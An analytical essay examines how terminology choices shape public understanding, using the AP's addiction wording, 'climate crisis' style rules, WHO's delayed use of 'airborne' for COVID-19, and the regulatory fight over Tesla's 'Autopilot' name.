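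Even a steep fall after 2017 would be hard to credit to the AP, because scientists, officials and editors were all hearing the same advice within a few years. American psychiatrists had replaced "abuse" with "substance use disorder" in their diagnostic manual in 2013, and the White House drug policy office had also issued guidance. In *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance*, Eschliman, Kokaze and colleagues (2025) looked for the older terms in summaries of research projects funded by the National Institute on Drug Abuse, rather than in news.

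The AP's entry also tells writers not to treat "addiction" and "dependence" as the same thing. A cancer patient who takes prescribed painkillers for months may become dependent, and suffer withdrawal on stopping, without being addicted. Using the correct word therefore gives readers accurate information about the patient, as well as changing the tone.

### "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency"

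In May 2019, the Guardian changed its style guide to advise writers to use "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate breakdown" rather than "climate change", because it considered the older phrase too gentle for what scientists were describing. It did not ban "climate change".

Other papers used the new terms too. In Toronto's daily newspapers, "climate crisis" appeared in 1,453 articles and "climate emergency" in 667 from 2018 to April 2021, according to a count published by Mount Royal University in Canada. Some of this had little to do with style guides, because governments were formally declaring climate emergencies in those years and reporters covering a declaration had to use its name.

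The Guardian wanted to raise alarm to what it considered the right level, whereas the other two rules were meant to reduce hostility. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested whether the terms raise alarm. It showed 2,333 people mock news posts on Twitter that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The posts were about the effects of climate change, action against it, or both. Each had a headline, an image and an opening line, and appeared to come from the AP.

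Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the choice of term did not affect fear, hope, belief that people can solve the problem together, support for climate policies or intention to take political action. But "climate emergency" slightly reduced how credible and newsworthy people found the posts.

If the researchers split people evenly, about 780 saw each term. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, so the experiment is good evidence that one post has at most a very small effect. People who read "climate emergency" every week for years might respond differently. Axios mentions that either support for action or disengagement could grow.

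An experiment published in 2024 gives the stronger terms even less support. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, and colleagues randomly assigned more than 5,000 Americans to questions about "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". People were more familiar with "climate change" and "global warming", and more concerned when they read those terms. Someone who has heard about "climate change" for 20 years has come to associate the phrase with worry, and associates a new phrase with less.

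### Why the effects are small

Gaebel and Kerst give the common explanation that people transfer their old associations to the new word, so any benefit is temporary. Japan is the best place to check this because it changed the name so completely. Students there still rated the two names differently 12 years later, so the transfer was not total. But the students and parents who knew that the names meant the same illness thought worse of the new one, as the explanation predicts. Everyone else could learn the old associations from the press, which printed the new name beside the same crime words as before.

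This explanation fits "climate crisis" badly. The Guardian wanted the new term to evoke the concern readers already felt about climate change and add to it. The 2024 experiment suggests that, for many people, the term did not evoke even their existing concern.

Readers may also hold views too firm for a word to shift, since most people who read about climate change made up their minds long ago. If so, conservative readers should be especially hard to move, or might even react against the stronger term. Grist describes a 2020 study in Taiwan in which "climate crisis" backfired among people with a conservative outlook. Feldman and Hart looked for differences by political ideology in their American sample and did not find that reaction.

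Their experiment contains better evidence against the firm-views explanation. The New Statesman (2021) reports that people who saw posts about the effects of climate change were more fearful, and less confident that anything could be done, than people who saw posts about action. So the subject of a single post could change the participants' feelings, although the name used for climate change did not. The addiction study is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the clinicians presumably had settled professional opinions about addiction and a label still affected one of those opinions.

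Firm views probably do limit changes in policy support, which people tie closely to their politics. A simpler account fits the other results in all three cases. Changing a name has an effect when the old name conveyed something that the context did not. "Abuser" suggested to the clinicians that the person was at fault, which the short description they read left open. "Mind-splitting disease" gave Japanese readers a frightening and false idea of the illness. "Climate emergency" in a post about wildfires repeats what the picture of the fire already shows.

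That would also explain why an effect measured on a paragraph shown on its own can disappear in a newspaper. The article around the word usually contains its own claims, and a headline about a stabbing affects what readers think of schizophrenia far more than the name of the diagnosis does.

### Dignity and the charge of taking sides

The Japanese families asked for a new name because the old one, "mind-splitting disease", humiliated them. As with "committed suicide", this is the best argument for a change, and it would hold even if no survey ever showed a fall in stigma. Patients are better off as soon as they no longer have to write the old name on a form.

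However, the people a rule is meant to protect do not always agree about the word. Undark's *The AP Learns to Talk About Addiction. Will Other Media Follow?* points out that twelve-step groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous, which play a part in at least 80% of American addiction treatment, encourage members to call themselves addicts or alcoholics. The AP handles this sensibly by exempting quotations, so its rule restricts how reporters describe people but not how people describe themselves.

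The other good argument is that psychiatrists changed how they told patients their diagnosis, the only change in behaviour that evidence links to any of these three rules. The case is unusual because the new word only had to make one conversation easier for a few thousand psychiatrists, who had chosen it themselves. The public did not need to learn anything. A rule for newspapers has to influence millions of readers who did not choose it and may not notice it.

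Critics object that replacement words also signal which side the writer is on. The Washington Examiner column *Word of the Week* calls the climate terms "newspeak" and argues that publications adopted them to promote the policies their editors prefer. The columnist had predicted in 2019 that the terms would not change anyone's beliefs, and Feldman and Hart's results are consistent with that. The small loss of credibility for "emergency" gives the objection some support, though Feldman and Hart did not find it confined to conservatives.

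"Climate change" is not a neutral baseline either. In the early 2000s the American political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to use the term because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". Scientists and public officials were also adopting it, for their own reasons. A paper that keeps "climate change" is therefore using a term that a political party once promoted, though most readers no longer hear it as partisan.

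The objection is weaker for addiction and schizophrenia. "People with heroin addiction" implies nothing about drug policy, and a reader who wants long prison sentences for drug dealers can use the phrase without compromising that view. "Emergency" implies that the situation calls for immediate action. A writer can defend that claim with evidence in a particular article, but a rule that applies the word to the whole subject puts the claim in every article, including one about a modest change to building regulations.

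Using the word that way also makes it less useful as a warning. If a newspaper calls the climate an emergency every day, its editors will need another way to warn readers of a heatwave that is likely to kill people tomorrow.

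## The World Health Organization and the word "airborne"

For decades, infection-control specialists reserved "airborne" for diseases that met set criteria, much as a newspaper might save "emergency" for rare events so that the word stays strong enough to warn people. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO applied those criteria and told the public that the disease was not airborne. Breathing in the virus turned out to be a major way of catching it, so the rule led to a missed warning.

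### What specialists meant by the word

WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief published on 29 March, set out the criteria for calling a disease airborne. Exhaled particles larger than 5–10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) were "respiratory droplets", and those smaller than 5 were "droplet nuclei". A disease was spreading by droplets if the large particles landed in the eyes, nose or mouth of someone within a metre. It was airborne only if it spread through droplet nuclei, which can float for a long time and infect people further away.

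The word also determined how hospitals protected their staff. Medical masks were enough for a droplet disease. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) describes full "airborne precautions" as including a special isolation room for the patient and a respirator (a tight-fitting mask that filters out fine particles) for each health worker. For COVID-19, WHO recommended airborne precautions only around procedures such as inserting a breathing tube, which can release fine particles.

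Most people would probably call a disease airborne if they could catch it by breathing it in. WHO's public notice *Coronavirus* (2020), also from late March, warned that people could be infected "by breathing in the virus" within a metre of a patient. A few lines later, it called the message "COVID-19 is airborne" incorrect and asked readers to help stop misinformation. Both statements could be true under the technical definition of "airborne", but readers who did not know that definition could reasonably conclude that the air in a room was safe if they stayed a metre from everyone.

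### Where the 5 micrometres came from

*How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traced the size limit back through the sources that health agencies cited. Many of the citations led to William Wells, an American researcher who studied tuberculosis with Mildred Wells in the 1930s. Large droplets from the mouth reach the ground while still wet, but small ones dry out first and leave a residue that floats. Wells put the dividing line at about 100 micrometres, which is 20 times the diameter in WHO's definition.

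The 5-micrometre figure came from research on how deep particles travel when people inhale them. In the 1930s and 1940s, scientists studying workplace air pollution found that only particles of about 1–5 micrometres reached the deepest parts of the lungs. This finding mattered for tuberculosis, which became the standard example of an airborne disease after an experiment with guinea pigs in a hospital ward. Later writers seem to have used this 5-micrometre limit as if it showed how long particles stay in the air. But a 5-micrometre particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air, and air movement indoors can keep it up longer.

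Randall and colleagues found no document that made this substitution explicitly, so their account of the mix-up is an inference. Some of them had also taken a side in the dispute over COVID-19. But even if their account is wrong, the speed at which particles fall is enough to show that the limit was in the wrong place.

People catch even airborne diseases mostly at close range, because exhaled particles are most concentrated near the person who breathed them out. Yet under the distance criterion, specialists took infections at close range as evidence of droplets. According to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022), the few diseases that specialists widely accepted as airborne before COVID-19 were those that clearly infected people in other rooms. A disease that people mainly inhaled during conversation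 was therefore unlikely to be accepted as airborne.

### From "NOT airborne" to "through the air"

On 28 March 2020, WHO posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter. The evidence in its own brief was weaker than that statement. WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases in which nobody had reported airborne transmission. It discounted a laboratory study that had found virus in airborne particles after three hours, because the researchers had produced the particles with a high-powered machine. WHO also called for more research and acknowledged that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its European counterpart already recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients.

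WHO treated a lack of proof of airborne spread as proof that there was none. A strict definition can justify waiting before calling a disease airborne, but it does not justify telling the public that the disease is *not* airborne, because it may still meet the criteria later.

In July, Morawska and Milton (2020), supported by 239 scientists, appealed to health agencies to recognise the danger of airborne transmission in *It is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*. They argued that a 5-micrometre droplet would drift tens of metres at typical indoor air speeds before reaching the floor. Morawska's university, QUT (2020), described a restaurant outbreak in which three groups of diners fell ill. Video showed no contact between the groups, and researchers modelled how the virus could have spread through the air.

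Benedetta Allegranzi, who led WHO's technical work on infection control, told reporters that evidence was emerging "but it is not definitive" (KPBS, 2020). Two days later, WHO accepted in an updated brief, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), that it could not rule out airborne spread at short range in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. But it added that nobody had demonstrated infection through the particles people release by breathing and talking.

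WHO required a demonstration of airborne transmission but accepted a plausible argument for infection from contaminated surfaces. The same brief acknowledged that no report had directly demonstrated surface infection either, yet called it "a likely mode of transmission" because researchers kept finding the virus on surfaces near patients and related viruses spread this way. The open letter also drew on evidence from other viruses. WHO did have some grounds for treating the two routes differently. Studies had found live virus on surfaces, but none had found it in air samples from real rooms, and in some reports health workers who wore only medical masks had avoided infection.

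WHO then changed its advice before it changed its wording. The July brief already recommended good ventilation, and in November 2020 WHO promoted ventilation as a way to control the virus. Jimenez and colleagues point out that this helps only against a virus that spreads through the air. On 30 April 2021 WHO acknowledged that transmission through aerosols (fine airborne particles) was important, but still did not use the word "airborne". Around that time, a senior official told an interviewer that the virus could be airborne, and that WHO avoided the word. WHO finally used it in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), a web page dated 23 December 2021, nearly 21 months after the tweet.

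The last eight months, from April 2021, are the best evidence that the word itself held back the warning. In 2020 WHO's experts mostly believed that droplets were responsible, so different vocabulary might have changed little in what they told the public. From April 2021 they accepted the danger but still avoided the word "airborne". Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist until November 2022, later said that WHO should have called the virus airborne "much much earlier", according to Doctors in Unite's *Where's the evidence Dr Nabarro* (2023).

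In April 2024 WHO published new terms, agreed with the public health agencies of Africa, China, Europe and the United States after more than two years of consultation. Under these terms, a disease spreads "through the air" if people inhale the particles, at any distance ("airborne transmission"), or if the particles land directly on their eyes, nose or mouth ("direct deposition"). WHO dropped the size limit and loosened the link between the word and the precautions, stating that short-range airborne spread does not automatically call for full airborne precautions. It has left its guidance on protection unchanged until further research. The technical meaning of "airborne" is now much closer to the ordinary one, though according to the report, health workers and the public will need training to understand "through the air".

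### The case for strict criteria

Under the old rules, calling COVID-19 airborne would have committed hospitals everywhere to expensive measures. The 2024 report warns that applying full precautions to every disease that spreads at short range would have legal, logistical and financial consequences and raises concerns about fair access to equipment. The BMJ reported in July 2020 that some members of WHO's infection-control committee worried that poorer countries would have to redesign their ventilation, which could have diverted money from treatment to a threat that scientists had not fully proved. Morawska replied that opening windows could be the most effective measure.

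Respirators were also in short supply. If WHO had announced that every health worker needed one, rich hospitals might have bought up stocks that poor ones needed. But the American and European agencies had already addressed the shortage by recommending airborne precautions and accepting medical masks where respirators ran out. Nurses who get that advice know that a mask is second best and can keep the windows open or spend less time at the bedside, which they would have no reason to do if they were told the disease was not airborne.

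WHO also risked raising a false alarm. *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long* (Sandman, 2022) lists earlier warnings about bird flu, SARS, MERS and swine flu, diseases that never caused the catastrophes health officials had feared. Peter Sandman, an American risk communication specialist, recalls that politicians in the European Parliament accused WHO of exaggerating swine flu to help drug companies sell vaccines. He thinks this made WHO wary of alarming people about COVID-19. He also argues that WHO's role in science is largely to certify what most experts agree on, and that it may be right to leave minority opinions to others.

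Sandman mainly objects to the tweet's certainty. He would have accepted a sentence about droplets that began "So far, most experts tentatively believe". That wording would have reported the consensus WHO was relying on without tying its reputation to a claim that might soon prove wrong.

### What the word changed in practice

The word's effect on official guidance is easier to show than its effect on the public. In the 2020 briefs, WHO linked respirators to airborne spread and recommended them only around certain procedures. It listed British guidance among the national rules consistent with its own. In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain's initial guidance on infection control was flawed because it assumed the disease spread by contact.

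Even so, the word seems to have had limited effect on the guidance. The December 2021 web page used "airborne" but still linked respirators for health workers to the same procedures as before. If the absence of the word had been the only obstacle to better protection, the advice should have changed when the word was adopted. Cost, supply and professional habit probably mattered as well.

This history does not show how many infections the delay caused. Jimenez and colleagues argue that earlier recognition would have led to earlier use of masks and ventilation, and less spending on surface disinfection and plastic screens. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not measure the effect. Randall and colleagues report that infections among health workers in Wuhan fell sharply once hospitals adopted full airborne precautions. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and much else changed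 in the city in those weeks, including the lockdown.

Comparing countries would not settle the question either. The CDC recommended airborne precautions in hospitals while describing droplets to the public, so the United States got both messages at once. A different word also might not have changed early public advice much. Donald Milton, who co-wrote the open letter, told NPR (2020) that staying six feet (about two metres) from others sounded reasonable for the average person, and he suggested opening windows and avoiding crowded vehicles.

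Morawska feared that people would feel fully protected if they followed the official advice. A survey could have tested this in 2020 by asking people whether they thought they could catch COVID-19 from someone across a room. It would not have shown whether the word "airborne" would have made them open a window or simply frightened them.

### Counting the cost of misses and false alarms

Whether strict criteria are worth having depends on how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. Suppose an agency examines 100 suspected hazards, 10 of them real, and can adopt either a strict or a loose rule for using its alarming word.

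| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards given the label | 5 | 20 |
| Real hazards labelled | 5 | 9 |
| Real hazards missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 11 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm | 100 | 31 |
| Total cost if they cost the same | 5 | 12 |

The loose rule avoids four misses but adds 11 false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a miss does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, the strict rule results in 5 × 20 = 100 units of harm and the loose rule in 20 + 11 = 31. If both mistakes do 1 unit of harm, the strict rule is better, at 5 units against 12.

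This leaves out the damage that false alarms do to trust. Under the loose rule, 11 of the 20 labels are wrong, and readers may start to ignore the word. Ignoring a warning about a real hazard does as much harm as a miss. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the loose rule loses its advantage once people ignore about 38% of its genuine warnings, assuming that they heed every warning under the strict rule. That is a wide margin, but an agency recently accused of faking a pandemic might not feel safe relying on it.

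The harm from wrongly calling a disease "airborne" depended on the measures that came with the word. Opening a window against a disease that spreads by touch does almost no harm, but isolation rooms and respirators are expensive, and other patients may need them. Because WHO's definition brought the full set of precautions, specialists had a good reason to be strict. But failing to call an airborne disease "airborne" would also do great harm, since a new and deadly virus was spreading around the world.

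### Safeguards for a reserved word

In March 2020 WHO needed a term for a disease that might be airborne. "Suspected airborne" could have brought the cheap measures first:

> COVID-19 is suspected to be airborne. Open windows and avoid crowded rooms. Health workers should wear respirators where supplies allow. We will review this assessment by 30 April.

This text would have been accurate whether the suspicion proved right or wrong. It would also have reserved "airborne" for confirmed cases, so the agency would not have had to choose between alarm and denial. The 2024 terms include no such label.

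Without a review date, awkward questions could be left at "suspected" indefinitely. WHO's March brief was due to expire after two years, which is far too long in a pandemic, though WHO replaced it within four months. It would also help to decide in advance what evidence would change the label. The March brief had asked for studies of whether live virus was present in the air around patients, and WHO could have announced what it would do if someone found it.

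The agency should also publish the result of each review, including any change of mind. Sandman describes health organisations rewriting web pages with no sign that the content is new. In 2005, his colleague Jody Lanard drafted six WHO guidelines on communicating about outbreaks. Member states adopted five and rejected the one about acknowledging and apologising for mistakes.

Finally, someone outside WHO's infection-control committee, such as the chief scientist, should have the power to override the rule. Randall and colleagues note that the committee included several experts on handwashing and none on airborne disease. A committee like that is poorly placed to notice that its own definition is wrong. The UK inquiry has recommended that decisions on infection control rest on clear structures and "a cautious approach to transmission risk" (Patient Safety Learning, 2026).

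The chief scientist should be able to attach "suspected" to a hazard over the committee's objections, for 30 days at a time, but not to remove a warning that the committee has issued. Otherwise a government worried about panic or a shortage of masks could press the chief scientist to remove the next warning.

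## "Autopilot" and the naming of driver-assistance systems

WHO avoided the word "airborne" for a disease that was airborne. Tesla, the American electric car maker, has faced the opposite complaint over "Autopilot", the name it gave a driver-assistance feature in 2014. Regulators and safety groups said the name overstated what the car could do. Drivers who believe such a name may rely on it at motorway speed, and researchers have observed some of them driving.

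SAE International, a body that writes engineering standards, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Level 1 the car controls either its speed or its position in the lane. At Level 2, called partial automation, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 up, the car drives while the system is on. A Level 3 car may still prompt a human to take over, a Level 4 car needs no human but works only in certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. Autopilot and its main competitors are Level 2 systems, so the human is the driver even when the car is steering.

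### What drivers infer from a name

In *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. This figure alone can't show how much of the mistake comes from the name, since people might expect the same of a system with a plainer name.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) directly compared the names of five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). In a 2018 telephone survey, a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers each answered questions about two of the systems, chosen at random, so about 800 people considered each name. The interviewers gave only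 the names, without mentioning the makers or explaining what the systems did.

When asked about Autopilot, 48% of respondents said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. With about 800 answers per name, a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Respondents were also most likely to consider reading a book, texting, talking on a phone and looking at the scenery safe with Autopilot. Six per cent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Teoh found much less variation among the other four names.

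Because the names were chosen at random, the survey works as an experiment on names, but it can't separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from that of its reputation. Many respondents had presumably read about Teslas that seemed to drive themselves. If a company renames its system, the car may keep its old reputation, as schizophrenia kept some of its old associations after it was renamed in Japan.

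Many drivers in the survey also underestimated Super Cruise. Cadillac designed it for driving with hands off the wheel, and a camera checks that the driver is looking ahead, yet no more than a third of drivers thought hands-off driving was safe with it. Nearly half thought it was safe with Autopilot, whose manual calls the steering function a "hands-on feature". Drivers therefore rated the two systems in the wrong order on this question, and toning down every name would not correct that.

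Technical terms may not help much either. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, an online sample of drivers rated 13 terms by who is responsible for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring, each on a scale from 1 (entirely the human) to 7 (entirely the vehicle). In several cases their ratings did not match the technical definitions.

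### One car under two names

Telephone surveys record what people think they would do, whereas Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, had 90 people drive a car. The participants came from around Washington, DC, and had never used a Level 2 system. They drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, with the badges and the system's real name hidden. Half were randomly assigned to learn about the system as "DriveAssist" and half as "AutonoDrive".

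The researchers changed more than the name. Both groups received the same accurate safety information, but the DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the car could do. The AutonoDrive booklet had a photograph of a smiling driver with hands behind the head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. Drivers learned about the system from the booklet, the video or a live demonstration. They then filled in questionnaires before and after driving about 31 miles of motorway.

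After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake. However, before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the other group that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. Super Cruise cannot take evasive action. The AutonoDrive group was also significantly more confident in 7 of 18 ordinary driving situations, and the differences in the other 11 were in the same direction but not significant.

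The table gives some of the later results. The first three rows cover people's beliefs after the drive, and the rest cover their behavior during it.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: knew the system does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Belief: knew it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Belief: thought the name made it sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |
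| Driving: time with hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Driving: time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Driving: took more than 5 seconds to retake control | 6% | 23% |

The effects on belief are the stronger finding. More than half of the AutonoDrive group finished the drive wrongly believing that the car would respond to vehicles beside it, although their materials stated otherwise. People in that group also said they were more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using the system, but these answers reflect only intentions because participants were not free to make phone calls on the road.

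The results for driving are harder to interpret. Super Cruise permits drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the AutonoDrive group was not misusing it by doing so. The gap shows greater confidence, and a driver with hands in the air may need longer to react. The closest thing to a safety test came when the system reached the end of its mapped road and gave back control without advance warning, using a flashing red light and a beep. The difference in slow reactions in the last row is roughly eight drivers against two. The effect of the branding was not significant (p = 0.22) at the four-second cut-off the researchers chose in advance. The researchers also stepped in when a driver was slow, and some drivers may have been waiting for the expert in the passenger seat to speak.

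Singer and Jenness acknowledge that they can't say how much of any difference came from the name. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% recognized that the name exaggerated the car's abilities, yet the group as a whole still overestimated them. This suggests that noticing an exaggeration doesn't fully protect people from it, but the smiling photograph may have contributed to the overestimate as much as the name did.

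They also cite a German simulator study of a Level 3 car, in which some people read an introduction that promoted trust and others read one that lowered it. The first group looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly when the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash. This is better evidence that a description can affect safety, though this study did not test a name either.

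### What driving teaches

In the Cadillac study, experience made some false beliefs more common, so a misleading name could matter beyond the first few trips. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve when they had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62% did. The groups' beliefs about collisions became more similar, with significant differences in only three of the eight situations after the drive, but this happened because the DriveAssist group became more confident. The AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly.

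The drive gave neither group reason to doubt the car, because it took place on a quiet road in dry daylight and few drivers met any of the situations in the questionnaire. Two earlier studies by Beggiato, Krems and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness describe, help to explain the pattern. In one, 51 people received a correct, incomplete or overly negative description of adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set distance from the car in front. After three simulated drives over six weeks, their beliefs had become more accurate, but those whose description had left out the problems trusted the system least. In the other, 15 people drove a real car ten times and tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered.

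Drivers learn about the failures they see, but the most dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 trips. After 200 trips, a driver has about an 82% chance of never having seen one (0.999^200). To a driver who hasn't, the car has a perfect record, and a name like "Autopilot" seems to fit.

Drivers also learn about these systems from sources other than the name. In one study near Boston, researchers interviewed car salespeople without identifying themselves and found that many gave inadequate or wrong descriptions of safety-critical systems. Drivers in Teoh's survey said they would consult a variety of sources to learn how to use a system. Teoh concludes that a name can't properly teach drivers how to use a system, but is one piece of information that should not mislead them.

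### Standard terms and common names

Engineers and consumer groups have each tried to agree on vocabulary. SAE's standard, J3016, defines the levels and lists terms to avoid, including "autonomous", "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic", which it treats as imprecise and prone to misuse for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. It also advises against "autonomous vehicle", because a system automates the driving, not the vehicle, and the same car may have features at several levels.

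J3016 suits engineers and lawyers, but car buyers need to know whether two cars have the same feature, which is hard to tell when carmakers sell similar features under many names. In 2019 AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power and the National Safety Council published a list of common names, and the US Department of Transportation endorsed it the following year. Its name for a system that steers and controls speed at the same time is "active driving assistance".

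Neither list is compulsory, and the common names were meant only to explain the features behind brand names, not to replace them. Carmakers have continued to use their own brands. Ford launched its Level 2 system as BlueCruise in 2021, after the list had come out, and Cadillac kept Super Cruise. Tesla sells a Level 2 system in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which contains one of the terms that J3016 advises against. Brand names can also confuse drivers when a carmaker reuses them. IIHS tested drivers on the display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz with a Level 2 system called Drive Pilot, and the company later gave the same name to a Level 3 system. An owner who moved from one to the other would have had quite different duties.

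The common names may have done better in manuals and on window stickers, where a carmaker can print them next to the brand name without giving anything up. The brand names have not converged. As with careful wording in press releases, the organisations that adopt a voluntary rule are mainly those that don't mind following it.

### California against Tesla

Regulators have objected to Tesla's names almost since Tesla introduced them. In October 2016, Germany's transport regulator wrote to Tesla asking it to stop advertising "Autopilot", to prevent "misunderstandings and false expectations", according to DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016). Tesla kept the name. A German association against unfair competition later sued, and a Munich court banned the name, but the ban did not take effect while Tesla appealed, according to Automobilwoche. Tesla then reportedly won the lawsuit (Loveday (2022), *Tesla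 Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*).

The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018) asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to investigate Tesla's marketing of Autopilot. The DMV licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, so it can stop a company from selling cars there. The DMV filed two complaints in July 2022, according to The Drive, and says it brought accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023.

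The California DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a sentence on Tesla's website that described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published the sentence in 2021, and the DMV said in 2025 that they still could not.

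In November 2025, after a five-day hearing, an administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the name Autopilot belonged to a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The DMV adopted the findings in December, but it put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension began. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

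Tesla responded quickly to the threat of suspension. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and would keep its licences. By then Tesla had also dropped Autopilot as a product nationwide, according to Electrek.

Tesla sued the same month to overturn the decision and regain the names. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

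#### Tesla's defence

In 2023 Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023)). Tesla's criticism of the delay is fair, but it doesn't help a driver who misunderstands the name today. The free-speech argument depends on whether the names mislead, because American constitutional law does not protect misleading advertisements.

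In its 2026 suit against the California DMV, Tesla says nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they did not make the car autonomous (Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*). It also argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

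Tesla can point out that 88 of 90 people in the Cadillac experiment understood that they had to keep watching the road, whatever the system's name. This supports the claim that disclaimers can convey the driver's duty. But a clear, accurate disclaimer can still leave people overestimating the system. Both groups had read accurate statements of its limits, yet the group given the more ambitious name and sales pitch credited the car with abilities it lacked.

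Teoh's survey is evidence of confusion among drivers in general, but weaker evidence about Tesla's customers, who had seen more than a name. It also tested "Autopilot" but not "Full Self-Driving". Neither study could show that the names caused crashes. American investigators have found that Autopilot was on, with no hands detected on the wheel, in several fatal crashes. That shows overreliance, but months of uneventful driving might explain it as well as the name does.

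### Voluntary standards and enforceable rules

Tesla changed the "Autopilot" name within 60 days because of the California case, after more than nine years of requests and criticism had failed to change it. Standards don't have that power over a company that profits from the name they discourage. But enforcement was slow to start. Almost eight years passed between the consumer groups' letter and the end of "Autopilot" in California's advertisements, and people who bought Teslas in the meantime saw the old marketing.

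It also needs a regulator with the right powers. In October 2026 a federal appeals court stopped Tesla buyers from suing as a single group over claims that the cars could fully drive themselves, because it found no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on the company's website (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The DMV could act against the advertisements without tracing who had read them.

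Laws against misleading advertising can rule out a product name but rarely specify a replacement, which J3016 and the common names provide. A regulator could combine the laws with these standards by requiring the common name, in equal type, wherever the brand appears. The label "BlueCruise, active driving assistance" is clumsy, but it lets buyers know that BlueCruise is the same kind of system as Super Cruise.

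### New names just outside the rule

Banning one name leaves a company free to choose another. Buyers in California no longer see "Autopilot", but they do see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which sounds considerably more capable. The DMV accepted the addition of "Supervised", but none of the studies above tested it, and there is reason to be sceptical. In a forecast phrase such as "likely (66–100%)", the brackets make the word more precise, whereas "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving" and readers have to decide which to believe.

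In 2026, European authorities used pressure and reward to get Tesla to offer a better name for its driver-assistance system, which it wanted approved across the European Union. The Dutch regulator, which approved the system in April, said that a car with it "is not self-driving" (Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026)). Germany's transport ministry then called the name misleading, and in September Tesla offered to sell the system as "Tesla Assisted Driving". In return, the German transport minister supports Tesla's push for European approval. Germany's federal road research institute also uses "assisted" for Levels 1 and 2, when the driver must constantly monitor the car.

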